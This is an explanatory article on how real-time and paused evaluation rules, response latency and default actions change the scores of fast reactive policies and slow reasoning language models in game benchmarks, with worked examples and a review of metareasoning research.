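# Real-time and turn-based evaluation of fast policies and slow deliberating models

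## What does it mean for an environment to wait for an agent?

Real-time and turn-based evaluation are two ways of testing an artificial agent in an environment that changes, such as a video game or a simulated road. In a turn-based (paused) evaluation, the environment stands still until the agent returns an action. In a real-time (live) evaluation, the environment keeps changing while the agent decides. The step semantics of an environment is the rule that determines when it moves to its next state and whether it waits for the agent's action first. This rule matters little for a program that answers within a few milliseconds, but it matters a great deal for a language model that reasons for twenty seconds before pressing a button, because a move that was safe when the model started reasoning may be fatal by the time it acts.

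### The agent loop and the cost of a token

An agent works in a loop. It observes the current state, perhaps as an image or a text description, then decides, then acts. The environment moves to a new state and the loop starts again. The policy is the part that turns observations into actions. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Ramstedt and Pal, 2019) defines it in the usual way, as a probability distribution over actions given the state. The definition doesn't specify how long the computation takes.

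A small neural network that has learned a game by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) usually works as a reactive policy, which maps each observation to an action quickly, with little or no looking ahead. A language model instead generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it makes a full pass through all its layers to compute the probability of every possible next token, given everything it has generated so far. Each pass needs the result of the previous one, so generating *n* tokens takes *n* steps in series. As *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) points out, the time grows with the length of the text however much parallel hardware there is.

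Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, calculate decoding time as the number of generated tokens multiplied by the time per token. Reading the prompt also takes time, but its share becomes negligible when the output is long. At 10 milliseconds per token, a five-token answer takes 0.05 seconds. Generating 2,000 tokens of reasoning first adds 20 seconds. A deliberating model is a language model that generates such reasoning before it gives an action. A decision model avoids this delay by scoring a fixed list of options in one pass, without generating text.

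*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed both kinds of model on the game Snake, including network delays. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning language model, took a median of 14.03 seconds to answer, while Jev, a decision model, took 0.33 seconds.

### The paused loop and the live loop

Wen and colleagues print the two ways of running an agent next to each other as code, and Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, give them as a pair of algorithms. Without the notation they come to this:

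```
PAUSED                                LIVE

observe the world                     observe the world
repeat until the game ends:           repeat until the game ends:
    start deciding                        start deciding, unless still busy
    wait until the answer is ready        wait one tick interval
    action = the answer                   if an answer is ready:


action = the answer


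else:


action = default action
    step the world with action            step the world with action
    observe the world                     observe the world
```

Programmers call the paused loop a blocking loop because the whole program halts until the answer is ready, whether that takes a millisecond or an hour. The live loop halts only for a fixed time. Each update of the simulated world is a tick, and the tick interval is the time between two updates. A shorter interval puts more time pressure on the agent.

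Unlike the paused loop, the live loop needs a default action, which the environment executes when no answer has arrived. Someone has to choose this action. Wen and colleagues chose continuing in the same direction for Snake and the road-crossing game Freeway, and standing idle for Overcooked, a cooperative kitchen game. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) includes the default behaviour in the formal definition of the environment, alongside its states, actions and rewards, because an environment that cannot pause is otherwise undefined at every step without an answer. Commercial games faced the same problem long ago. *Ultima III* (1983) issued a "pass" command if the player took too long, and the enemies took their turns.

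If the agent needs a time $L$ to answer and the tick interval is $\Delta$, the answer takes effect at tick number $\lceil L/\Delta \rceil$ after the observation (the brackets mean rounding up), and the default action fills the $\lceil L/\Delta \rceil - 1$ ticks before it. If $L$ never exceeds $\Delta$, there are no default ticks, so the "else" branch never runs. Every answer takes effect in the state the agent chose it for, and the live loop goes through the same states as the paused loop. The only difference is some idle waiting at the end of each tick. Schneider and colleagues say the same of their own algorithms, where the real-time one becomes the synchronous one if the update interval is long enough.

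The interval has to be long enough for the slowest answer, so average response times can mislead. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a language model that its maker Xiaomi promotes for fast inference, had a median response of 0.55 seconds on Snake in the timings by Pan and colleagues. That fits inside the game's interval of 667 milliseconds, but one answer in twenty took 1.39 seconds or more. In a game with its own clock, an observation may also fall in the middle of a tick, and then even a response shorter than the interval can miss the next update. When responses take much longer than a tick, nearly all the moves are default actions. With a response of 14.03 seconds and a tick of 667 milliseconds, the game makes 21 default moves for each move the model chooses.

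Ramstedt and Pal use a stricter version of live interaction, in which the agent always gets exactly one time step to choose. The state moves on during that step, so an action computed from state $s_t$ applies to state $s_{t+1}$, whereas in the paused loop it applies to $s_t$ itself. They prove that either scheme can imitate the other. A live problem becomes turn-based if the description of the state includes the action already under way, and chess fits into the live scheme with a marker for whose turn it is. Learning algorithms can still perform differently under the two schemes. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method for continuous control, trains a fast policy, but it did worse on live versions of simulated tasks, with their single step of delay, than on the turn-based versions.

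### Where the blocking loop came from

A chess position does not change while a player thinks, even if a clock limits the thinking time. Similarly, each turn in a turn-based video game represents a fixed amount of game time, however long the player takes. In the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework of reinforcement learning, the state also stays the same until the agent acts, and the action leads to a reward and a next state. Ramstedt and Pal consider this framework well suited to board games. They write that researchers applied it to real-time problems by using "tricks", such as pausing the simulator during action selection or making sure that the selection takes negligible time.

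There was a strong practical argument for the pause. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, turned games for the Atari 2600 console into test problems by running them in an emulator. The emulator produces 60 frames per second in real time and up to 6,000 at full speed. Their learning agents trained for 5,000 episodes of at most five minutes each, so one run could involve 17 days of continuous play. At a hundred times real-time speed, the emulator gets through the same play in a little over four hours. This is possible only if the program, rather than a clock, advances the game from frame to frame.

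The same arrangement also let the game run slower than real time. Bellemare and colleagues tested two planners, search methods that looked for a good move by trying out possible futures in the emulator. The planners took about 15 seconds to choose each action, which covered five frames, or a twelfth of a second of play. At that rate, 180 times slower than real time, a full five-minute episode took about 15 hours to compute. Together, the planners beat both the learning agents and the simple baselines on 49 of 55 games. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the better planner scored 5,132 points against 665 for the best learner. Besides having more time, the planners could look ahead in a perfect copy of the game, which the learners could not. Still, this was already a contest between fast policies and slow deliberation, and the slow methods won it in an emulator that waited for each action, which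 the console would not have done.

The blocking loop became a convention with OpenAI Gym, a software toolkit that Brockman, Cheung and colleagues wanted to be "maximally convenient and accessible" (*OpenAI Gym*, 2016). It put Atari games, the board game Go and simulated robots behind one interface. The user's program calls a function named "step" with an action and gets back an observation and a reward. The toolkit described only the environment and left the agent entirely to the user, so it did not account for the time an agent takes. Brockman and colleagues cared about the speed of learning, but one simple way they proposed to measure it was to count episodes. They listed connecting the interface to physical robots, which do not pause, as a future direction.

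Gym became the de facto standard, and its maintained successor, Gymnasium, kept the design. Gymnasium's step function is "the only mechanism of moving the simulation forward" (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, *Gymnasium*, 2024). Even its TimeLimit component, which cuts an episode short, counts steps rather than seconds.

This simplification was harmless for a small network that answers almost at once, but language models are tested through the same interface and lack that speed. *AtariBench* (2026) runs 20 fast-paced Atari games for models that process images and text, on the same emulator framework and through Gymnasium, and the environment pauses during inference. In one of these games, *Assault*, an enemy projectile reaches the player's ship about two tenths of a second after it first appears. Such pausing is common. Pan and colleagues sorted fourteen entries from earlier benchmarks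 by how they treat time, counting the paused and live modes of one benchmark separately. Nine do not test a world that moves during inference, including the game suites SmartPlay and BALROG as well as WebArena and OSWorld, which set tasks on websites and desktop computers.

### A late turn in Snake

In Snake, the player steers a growing chain of squares towards food, and a collision ends the game. Pan and colleagues include it in RealtimeBench, their set of 180 game tasks, at 1.5 moves per second, so each tick lasts 667 milliseconds. The harness is the code between the model and the environment that builds observations, offers legal actions and applies the model's answers. It sends the model a description of the board, and the snake keeps moving in its last direction until an answer comes.

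In one recorded case the snake is moving down and the model answers LEFT. The timeline looks like this if the observation coincides with tick 201:

| Time since observation | Tick | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 201 | The harness sends the board. A turn to the left is safe. |
| 667 ms | 202 | No answer has arrived. The snake moves one square down. |
| 824 ms | between ticks | The answer LEFT arrives. |
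| 1,333 ms | 203 | The snake turns left, into a decoy that kills it. |

Response latency is the time from an observation to the agent's answer, here 824 milliseconds. Action age is the time from the observation to the moment the chosen action takes effect, including any scheduling delay. On this timeline it is about 1,333 milliseconds, because the answer had to sit for half a second until the next tick. With $t^o$ for the observation, $t^r$ for the response and $t^a$ for the application of the action, the definitions are

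$$L = t^r - t^o, \qquad A = t^a - t^o.$$

The outcome depends on the state at $t^a$, when the action took effect. By then the observation was stale, meaning it no longer described the world. An observation can be old without being stale. If the square to the left had also been free one row further down, the late turn would have done no harm.

The effect of latency in this example comes in jumps. An answer 160 milliseconds sooner would have arrived in time for tick 202 and turned the snake on the row where LEFT was safe. Slowing the answer to 1,300 milliseconds would have made no difference.

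LEFT was a fine move for the board at tick 201 but the wrong one for tick 203. An agent that expected to need more than one tick could have foreseen this, because a snake without new orders goes straight on. The Snake harness supplies information about response delay and lets the agent specify how many ticks to hold back a turn. This agrees with the analysis by Riemer and colleagues, in which an agent in a deterministic environment loses no reward to delay itself, only to the ticks spent on default actions. So the snake died partly because the agent answered slowly and partly because its answer didn't account for the delay.

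### What the two scores measure

If the game instead pauses while the model deliberates in the same case, the harness applies LEFT to the board at tick 201 and the snake survives. The model, board and answer are the same, and only the step semantics have changed.

The designers of evaluations disagree about which result to record. In a real-time game, a slower model faces a harder state by the time it acts. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 34 browser games, argues that this confounds thinking time with playing ability. Its software can therefore pause the game, so that "scores then reflect what the agent decides". *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a different work from Pan and colleagues' RealtimeBench, similarly objects that wall-clock tests tie the result to the inference speed of one deployment, so the same model would get a different score on faster servers.

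*GPTNT* (2026), by contrast, treats latency in its default mode as "part of the task, rather than an artefact to be controlled for". It tests pairs of models on *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, in which one player handles a bomb and another gives instructions from a manual. The game can pause while a model generates its response, but by default the bomb's timer keeps running.

These positions conflict only if a single number has to serve for both. A paused score measures how good an agent's choices are when the environment stays still while the agent decides. A live score measures how far the agent gets in a world running at a certain speed, given its latency and the default action taken while it decides. A high paused score does not guarantee a high live one. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-6.1-sol was ahead of Jev in most of their paused games but fell behind it once the games kept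 running. A low live score can result from bad choices or from good choices made too late.

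## How can an evaluation make thinking cost time?

In a live evaluation, an agent's score depends on the rule for how far the world advances when the agent thinks. A designer can run the world on a real clock, advance it according to the number of tokens the model generates, or pause it while the model computes and move it forward afterwards. The choice of rule determines which differences between agents affect the score.

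We can compare the rules using one example. A deliberating model writes 2,000 tokens for each decision at 100 tokens a second, so each answer takes 20 seconds. A reactive policy answers in 20 milliseconds. Ticks are 250 milliseconds apart, each action lasts one tick, and the game lasts 240 ticks, or one minute of game time. An answer that is ready exactly when a tick is due counts for that tick.

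### Full pause

If the game pauses for every answer, both agents make 240 decisions and neither misses a tick. The model needs 80 minutes of real time to finish the minute of play, while the policy needs about five seconds.

Pausing the environment while an agent thinks prevents outside delays from making its action late. *OmniGameArena* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for the main results on its twelve new games. It calls commercial models over the internet, where delays vary for reasons unrelated to a model's ability.

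A full pause favours agents that benefit from long computation, because an answer of 20,000 tokens uses no more game time than one of 20. A single results table can also mix timing rules. In Lin and colleagues' table, the game paused for the vision-language models, which take in images and text, while two specialised game policies, NitroGen and Open-P2P, ran under the real-time protocols from their original papers.

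### A wall clock with two buffers

In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a 3D shooting game for several agents that runs in real time. The environment and each agent have their own threads, which are parts of a program that run alongside each other. Each agent also has two small stores in memory, an observation buffer that holds the latest observation with a version number and an action buffer that holds the latest answer.

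The environment thread and the agent thread run without waiting for each other. At each tick, the environment thread checks the action buffer. If there is an action, the thread executes it once and empties the buffer. Otherwise it executes the default action, which in this game is to do nothing. It then updates the game, replaces the old observation with the new one and sleeps until the next tick. Meanwhile, the agent thread takes the latest observation, computes an answer, puts it in the action buffer and looks for an observation with a new version number.

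In the example, the model starts with the observation at time zero and answers after 20 seconds, in time for tick 80. The game executes the default action at the 79 ticks before that. Over the whole minute, the model makes three decisions and misses 237 ticks. It also reads only three or four of the observations, because each new one overwrites the last. The policy answers after 20 milliseconds and then waits for the next observation, so it makes one decision per tick, or 240 in total, and a policy ten times as fast would make the same number.

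A tiny delay can reduce the number of decisions the model makes. If each answer took 20.001 seconds, the first would miss tick 80 and the third would arrive just after the end of the minute, so the model would make two decisions instead of three.

Wang and colleagues measure the share of ticks at which the environment receives a new action, which they call the effective action frequency. For the model in the example it is 3 in 240, or 1.25%. They also tested how this share changes when they add an artificial delay to the same model. Without the delay, Qwen 3.5 27B, running on their own hardware with a tick of 250 milliseconds, supplied a new action at 74% of ticks. Its median latency of 210 milliseconds fits inside a tick, but one answer in ten took 471 milliseconds or more. With three extra seconds of delay, the share fell to 8%, almost exactly the tick length divided by the new median latency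 (250/3,210), and the average score fell from 0.33 to 0.12.

A fast agent should hardly notice the difference between this clock and a pause. To check, the same researchers ran a simple rule-based bot that answers in a tenth of a millisecond or less. Its average score was 0.31 with pauses, 0.33 with a tick of 250 milliseconds and 0.34 with a tick of 40 milliseconds. They chose the longer interval to approximate human reaction time and the shorter one because it is common in robotics. (The paper labels 250 milliseconds as 5 Hz, but it makes four updates a second.)

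In an evaluation that uses a wall clock, the world runs at a constant speed and all the time between an observation and the resulting action counts. This favours reactive policies and models on fast servers. The simulator must also keep up. With a limit of 40 milliseconds per update, the shooting game could handle 16 agents that receive numbers, but only eight that receive images and depth maps.

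### Tokens as a clock

Token-based time replaces the real clock with a simulated one that advances by a fixed amount for each generated token. Wen and colleagues base their clock on the formula $T = N \times \tau$, where $T$ is the decoding time, $N$ is the number of tokens and $\tau$ is the time per token. Their software, Real-Time Reasoning Gym, updates the game each time the agent generates a set number of tokens.

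At 100 tokens a second, a tick of 250 milliseconds corresponds to 25 tokens. The model's 2,000 tokens take 80 ticks, so it makes three decisions in the minute, as it did on the wall clock. The policy generates no tokens, so a designer has to count its answers as zero tokens or convert its 20 milliseconds into two. Either way, it makes 240 decisions, one per tick.

The token clock treats server speed as constant. The same text takes the same number of ticks on any machine, so another laboratory can repeat the test without matching the hardware. The clock favours models that reach a decision in few tokens. It also favours models that take longer to compute each token, because every token counts the same.

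Wen and colleagues set their ticks at between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, which makes their worlds much slower than the one in the example. At 100 tokens a second, even a 4,000-token tick would last 40 seconds. A deliberating model that needed 2,000 tokens per answer would finish within every tick and make 240 decisions in 240 ticks, just like the policy. So "real-time" can refer to a game that updates 25 times a second or to one that updates every few minutes.

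### Adding the delay afterwards

Latency injection pauses the world while the model computes, then advances it by a measured or chosen delay before applying the action. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for Atari games, the shooting game Doom, driving and quadrotor drone control. For each decision, its harness advances the world by the model's median latency while the agent's previous action continues.

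In the example, the game moves forward 20 seconds for each answer from the model, so the model again gets three decisions in a minute. The third can fall just outside the minute, depending on how the harness rounds and when it takes the next observation. Rounding also affects the policy. A simulator that moves only in whole ticks must round the policy's 20-millisecond delay down to zero or up to a full tick, which is more than twelve times the real delay. If it rounds down, the policy gets 240 decisions.

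Using the median latency for every decision keeps random server delays from affecting an individual run, but it also hides slow answers. A harness that used it for Xiaomi's MiMo model on Snake would treat every answer as arriving within one tick, even though the slowest took more than two. It would also assign the same delay to a quick reaction in an emergency as to a long deliberation when nothing is happening. The rule therefore favours agents whose latency varies a lot, and it does not reward an agent for answering faster when time is short.

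Lin and colleagues inject the delay in a second mode of their benchmark, but they count only the inference time that the model's server reports. Suppose the answer in the example takes 20 seconds to generate and spends another two seconds in a queue and on the network. The model would make two decisions in the minute by wall-clock time, but three if only inference time counts. Chen and colleagues would count the extra two seconds, since their latencies for hosted models include the service and the network.

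Counting only inference time favours models on busy or distant servers. It is also hard, because many providers don't report this time in a usable form. Lin and colleagues could use it for only four of their twelve agents. They left out the other eight because their timings also included queues, network transfers and repeated requests.

### Time in the tasks but not in the thinking

Robotouille, a simulated kitchen that tests how language models plan, has a different kind of delay. Boiling or frying takes several steps, and the agent can do other work in the meantime. Robotouille calls this asynchronous planning. Unlike the shooting game with its asynchronous threads, the simulation pauses until the agent makes each decision, so the agent has unlimited time to think.

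Both agents in the example would make 240 decisions under this rule without missing a tick. If a pot takes 40 steps to boil, an agent that stands next to it wastes 40 steps, whether it takes 20 milliseconds or 20 seconds to choose each one. The rule fixes how long tasks take, and it favours the same slow, careful agents as a full pause does. A good score shows that an agent can plan around delays in the world, but not whether it can cope with delays caused by its own thinking.

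### Defaults, sequences and endings

Two live evaluations with the same tick can still produce different scores because of smaller settings, such as the default action. In the shooting game an action lasts one tick, so the slow model's character would move for three quarters of a second in a minute and stand still for the rest. If the game repeated the last action instead, as Chen and colleagues do, a single "forward" would keep the character walking for 20 seconds, which might help on an open field but be fatal near a cliff.

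In LastStand, one of the games by Lin and colleagues, the floor falls away tile by tile and the best strategy is to stand still on a safe tile. They suggest this is one reason two of their four models did better there with the delay than without it. Default actions also hide missing answers. Chen and colleagues' harness executes a fallback action when an answer is missing or invalid, which happened in 7.2% of the decisions by one very small model.

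Some harnesses let an agent send several actions in one answer. The language models tested by Lin and colleagues send short sequences of keyboard and mouse actions, and NitroGen produces 18 gamepad actions from a single frame. If the slow model in the example sent 80 actions at a time, it would still make three decisions but would miss 79 ticks instead of 237. However, the last action of each full sequence would take effect 39.75 seconds after the observation it was based on. Long sequences therefore help a slow agent in a predictable world but help little when unexpected changes are frequent. They also make the share of ticks with an action a poor measure of how quickly an agent can respond.

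Another setting is how much information about time the agent receives. Wang and colleagues include the seconds left in the episode in the observation, and their prompt warns that the environment continues while the agent reasons. The agent can therefore tell when the episode will end, but not how much time will pass before its next action takes effect. It could work out this delay by comparing the clock across several turns, but only if it receives earlier observations as well as the current one. Wen and colleagues number the turns in their prompts. Lin and colleagues record the time of each frame, but their prompt contains only instructions, recent frames with the model's answers, and the current frame. Withholding information about time disadvantages a slow agent more than a fast one, which has little delay to allow for.

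Finally, an episode can end after a set number of decisions or a set span of world time. The two limits are equivalent if the game pauses while the player thinks. If the game keeps running, a limit of 100 decisions gives the policy in the example 25 seconds of play and the model more than 33 minutes, while a limit of 100 ticks gives the policy 100 decisions and the model one. Wen and colleagues stop after 100 ticks. Wang and colleagues stop after five minutes, in which the slow model could make 15 decisions and the policy 1,200.

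The effect of a missed tick also depends on the scoring. In Freeway, Wen and colleagues deduct a point for each extra step on the way across the road. In the competitive level of the shooting game, survival time makes up a quarter of the score, so an agent can gain points while doing nothing, as long as nobody hits it.

### Whose speed does a wall clock measure?

*Realtime-Bench* objects to wall-clock tests because their scores depend on the server, and the example shows how much. Suppose a provider moves the model to faster hardware, and it now generates 200 tokens a second. It writes the same text and chooses the same actions, but two of the five rules give a different count:

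| Timing rule | Model at 100 tokens/s | Same model at 200 tokens/s | Reactive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 240 decisions, 0 ticks missed | 240 decisions, 0 missed | 240 decisions, 0 missed |
| Wall clock | 3 decisions, 237 missed | 6 decisions, 234 missed | 240 decisions, 0 missed |
| Token clock, 25 tokens per tick | 3 decisions, 237 missed | 3 decisions, 237 missed | 240 decisions, 0 missed |
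| Latency injection | 3 decisions, 237 missed | 6 decisions, 234 missed | 240 decisions, 0 missed |
| Task durations, free thinking | 240 decisions, 0 missed | 240 decisions, 0 missed | 240 decisions, 0 missed |

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that server load, network conditions and request routing can affect the latency of commercial models and make it hard to reproduce exactly. They gave each agent its own account so that the providers' rate limits would not slow it down, and they published their network measurements. A round trip over the network took 33 milliseconds, only about 1% of the 3.2 seconds that Gemini 3.1 Pro needed for a typical answer. With a tick of 40 milliseconds, though, the round trip would use up most of the tick even if a remote model needed no computing time.

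Gemini's median latency also differed between experiments in the same paper, from 3,235 milliseconds in the main tests to 3,047 in a later comparison with the same kinds of input on two of the four levels. The 188-millisecond gap is three quarters of the longer tick. Timings of the decision model Jev have been steadier. Chen and colleagues measured a median of 0.32 seconds, almost exactly what Pan and colleagues found on Snake, an entirely different task.

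The way a model delivers its answer can affect latency more than these fluctuations do. Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna through two interfaces. When it wrote out its probabilities as text, the median latency was 1,276 milliseconds. It took 140 milliseconds through OpenAI's Decisions API, which returns probabilities without generating text. Gemma 4 31B took 60 milliseconds when the harness only read the probabilities of the answer labels, and about 300 milliseconds in the shooting game, where it received an image and had to write out an action with seven fields. Both groups ran Gemma on their own hardware.

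Latency therefore depends on the whole system, including the model, the interface, the server and the form of the answer. Anyone planning to use the system in a live setting needs to know this combined latency, since a robot's surroundings keep changing while a busy server responds. But a wall-clock score gives little information about the model alone, and it can go out of date when the provider changes its hardware. Publishing the latencies with the scores helps. Running the same model with several injected delays, as Wang and colleagues did with Qwen, is better still, because readers can then look up the score for the delay they expect on their own system.

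### Does a token clock keep real time?

Wen and colleagues checked their token clock against real time. They used the official interface of DeepSeek, the company whose models they tested, and fitted a straight line to the total runtime $T$ and the number of generated tokens $N$ in all their runs:

$$T = 0.0473\,N + 334.55 \ \text{seconds}, \qquad R^2 = 0.9986.$$

Runtime rose by about 47 milliseconds with each additional token, and a linear fit accounted for almost all of its variation. The games were then run on a real clock with six minutes per tick, roughly the time needed to generate 8,000 tokens, so a full game of 100 ticks lasts ten hours. In all three games, the agents ranked in the same order as on the token clock at medium difficulty. A system that combines a fast and a slow model came first, the fast model alone second, and the slow reasoning model alone last.

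They repeated the comparison with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on hard versions of the games. This time a tick lasted 350 seconds. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Game | Clock | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 8,000 tokens | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Freeway | 350 seconds | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Snake | 8,000 tokens | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Snake | 350 seconds | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
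| Overcooked | 8,000 tokens | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Overcooked | 350 seconds | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

The designs ranked in the same order again, but some of the scores changed a good deal. On Snake, the combined system's score rose from 0.35 to 0.60. The token clock was therefore a reasonable guide to which design would win on the real clock, but was less reliable for the margin.

The fitted line also has a fixed part, which the simple formula for token-based time leaves out. It is 334.55 seconds, about the time needed to generate 7,000 tokens. Over a game of 100 ticks, that is 3.3 seconds per tick, which hardly matters when a tick lasts six minutes. In the worked example, where a tick lasts 250 milliseconds, the same overhead would take more than 13 ticks per decision. So the near-perfect fit supports the token clock for long answers in slow worlds, with one provider and one family of models,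 but not for short answers in fast worlds.

Reading the input is one cost that a token clock misses. It is negligible only next to a long output, and game agents often write very little. In the shooting game, Gemini 3.1 Pro took 1.5 seconds to answer when it received only text, 3.0 seconds with an added image and 3.8 seconds with depth and sound as well. Its answer had the same seven fields each time. A clock that counted only those output tokens would have treated these cases as about equally fast. (Some of the extra time may have gone into uploading the data.)

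Model size causes a similar problem. The models that Chen and colleagues ran locally without generating text had median latencies ranging from 21 to 228 milliseconds, but on a token clock they would all take no time. Among the hosted models, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 132 tokens per request and GPT-6 Astra averaged 55, yet their median latencies were almost the same, at 2.3 and 2.2 seconds.

Models also use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If the same written reasoning is 2,000 tokens for one model and 2,400 for another, the clock in the example advances 80 ticks for the first and 96 for the second, even if both finish at the same moment.

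A token clock also needs a rule for agents that run two models at once. If each model has its own stream of 8,000 tokens per tick, the agent can do up to twice as much computing in the same simulated time. Wen and colleagues tested their combined system with separate streams and with the two models taking turns on one stream. Sharing a stream lowered its score from 0.84 to 0.72 on Freeway and from 0.92 to 0.85 on Overcooked, but raised it from 0.54 to 0.58 on Snake. The system still beat either model alone in all three games, so the extra computing was not the main source of its lead.

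Wen and colleagues warn that comparisons between different models on their clock may be unfair, because tokenizers and architectures differ. They intend it for comparing ways of building an agent from the same model or model family. Comparing a small neural network with a deliberating language model is outside that scope, because the clock counts tokens and the network generates none. That comparison needs latencies in seconds and a description of the hardware and service that produced them.

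## When does more thinking stop paying?

The timing rule determines how many ticks an agent loses by thinking. Whether the thinking is worth those ticks depends on how much it improves the action. Researchers designing robots that had to plan while the world changed studied this trade-off in the late 1980s. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) warned that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the agent's assumptions.

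### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of Metareasoning*, treated each computation as an action with a benefit and a cost. (Metareasoning is reasoning about how much to reason.) The value of a computation $c$ is the improvement it should bring to the decision, minus the cost of the time it takes:

$$V(c) = \mathbb{E}[U(a_c)] - \mathbb{E}[U(a_0)] - C(t_c).$$

Here $a_0$ is the best action the agent has found so far, $a_c$ is the action it will prefer after the computation, and $U$ measures how good an action is if the agent takes it without delay. $C(t_c)$ is how much the agent loses by spending time $t_c$. The agent should keep computing as long as some computation has a positive value, and then act.

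*Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes Russell and Wefald's book on the subject, gives two reasons a computation can be worthless. Either the delay outweighs the improvement in the decision, or the computation can't change the decision. For example, when a snake has only one safe direction, a deliberating model that writes 2,000 tokens delays its move without improving it.

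Pausing the world sets $C(t_c)$ to zero. Any computation that might improve the choice is then worth doing, even if it takes an hour and raises the expected score by a hundredth of a point. A paused evaluation therefore can't show when an agent should have stopped thinking.

Deadlines can also limit how much thinking is useful. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) write that in most planning, "having the right answer too late is tantamount to not having it at all". They describe a robot beside a conveyor belt that has to classify each object after it comes into view from behind a partition and before it reaches the end of the belt. Longer analysis makes a correct classification more likely, but a faster belt leaves less time for it.

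An "anytime algorithm" has an answer ready whenever it is interrupted, and its answers improve in a well-behaved way the longer it runs. Its performance profile is the curve of answer quality against thinking time. On many of these curves, each extra second improves the answer less than the one before. If a robot has several objects to handle on a conveyor belt, it should give the next slice of time to the object whose answer will improve most.

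Dean and Boddy contrast this with "one-shot improvement", where a procedure produces no useful result until a fixed time has passed and doesn't improve it afterwards. A deliberating model that writes its action at the end of its reasoning roughly fits this description. If the deadline comes first, the robot falls back on a default reaction. In Dean and Boddy's analysis, one-shot procedures can do well if the available time hardly varies and the designer has tuned the procedure to it. When the available time varies a lot, they expect procedures that improve gradually to do better.

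### A worked example of the crossover

The numbers in this example are invented. A fast policy picks the right action 60% of the time and acts at once. A slow model picks the right action 95% of the time but acts five ticks late. At each tick the situation stays the same with probability $s$, and an action chosen for a situation that has since changed earns nothing. The fast policy scores 0.60, and the slow model scores

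$$0.95 \times s^5.$$

In a paused game no ticks pass, so the slow model wins by 0.95 to 0.60. In a live game it still wins at $s = 0.95$, scoring about 0.74, but at $s = 0.90$ it scores only 0.56 and loses. The slow model wins only if the chance that its situation lasts until it acts, $s^5$, is greater than the ratio of the two agents' accuracies, 0.60/0.95, or about 63%. The two agents tie at $s \approx 0.91$.

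The longer the delay, the more stable the world must be for the slow model to beat the fast policy. On Snake, GPT-6.1-sol's median answer takes effect 22 ticks after the observation. With that delay and the same two accuracies, the crossover would be at $s = 0.979$, and the slow model would do better only above it. Wen and colleagues have since measured such crossovers with language models.

The example offers only two amounts of thinking, none and five ticks. Suppose that a third agent runs an anytime algorithm whose accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, 85%, 90%, 93% and finally 95% over the same five ticks. Its expected score depends on when it stops:

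| Chance that the situation lasts a tick | Act at once | 1 tick | 2 ticks | 3 ticks | 4 ticks | 5 ticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 | **0.95** |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.77 | **0.77** | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.68 | **0.69** | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | **0.60** | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

At $s = 0.90$ the slow model loses to the fast policy, but an agent that thinks for two ticks beats both. The slow model may have lost only because it deliberated for too long, so its defeat doesn't show that deliberation is useless at that speed.

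### Acting more often

So far each agent has made a single decision. In a game that lasts 60 ticks and gives a point for every right action, the fast policy can act at every tick and scores 36 points on average. The slow model acts 12 times and averages at most 11.4 points, even if the world never changes. It loses at every value of $s$, so this game has no crossover. The single-decision comparison applies only when the decisions that affect the score are at least five ticks apart.

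The fast policy also makes 24 mistakes in those 60 ticks, which matters little if it can undo each one at the next tick. But if every mistake is fatal, the policy has only an 8% chance of surviving its first five actions ($0.6^5$).

The example also gives the slow model zero credit for any late action, although such an action may still help if the old observation remains accurate, or may do harm if it doesn't. It leaves out the effects of the default action while the slow model is thinking. It also assumes that changes can't be predicted, but an agent that can predict the next five ticks can choose an action for the state it will be in when it acts.

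The result also depends on the delay being fixed, so the average delay alone does not predict the winner. If half of the slow model's answers came immediately and the other half took ten ticks, the average would still be five ticks. But at $s = 0.90$ the model's score would rise from 0.56 to 0.64, enough to beat the fast policy, provided that the quick answers were as accurate as the slow ones.

### Tileworld

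In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff studied the trade-off through controlled experiments in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent brings tiles to holes and avoids obstacles while objects appear and disappear. They varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took and how firmly the agent stuck to its plans. Commitment helped their agents because it reduced the time they spent reconsidering plans.

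The agent in the original Tileworld had little to deliberate about, because its only goal was to fill holes and every way of filling a particular hole earned the same score. Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer version in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. Her agent also had to maintain its fuel supply and stockpile tiles, and it scored more for a tile whose shape matched the hole. It could carry several tiles at once, but a heavier load burned more fuel.

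Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where one tick is the time the agent needs to move one square. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered its options before finishing its current plan, while the least committed stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

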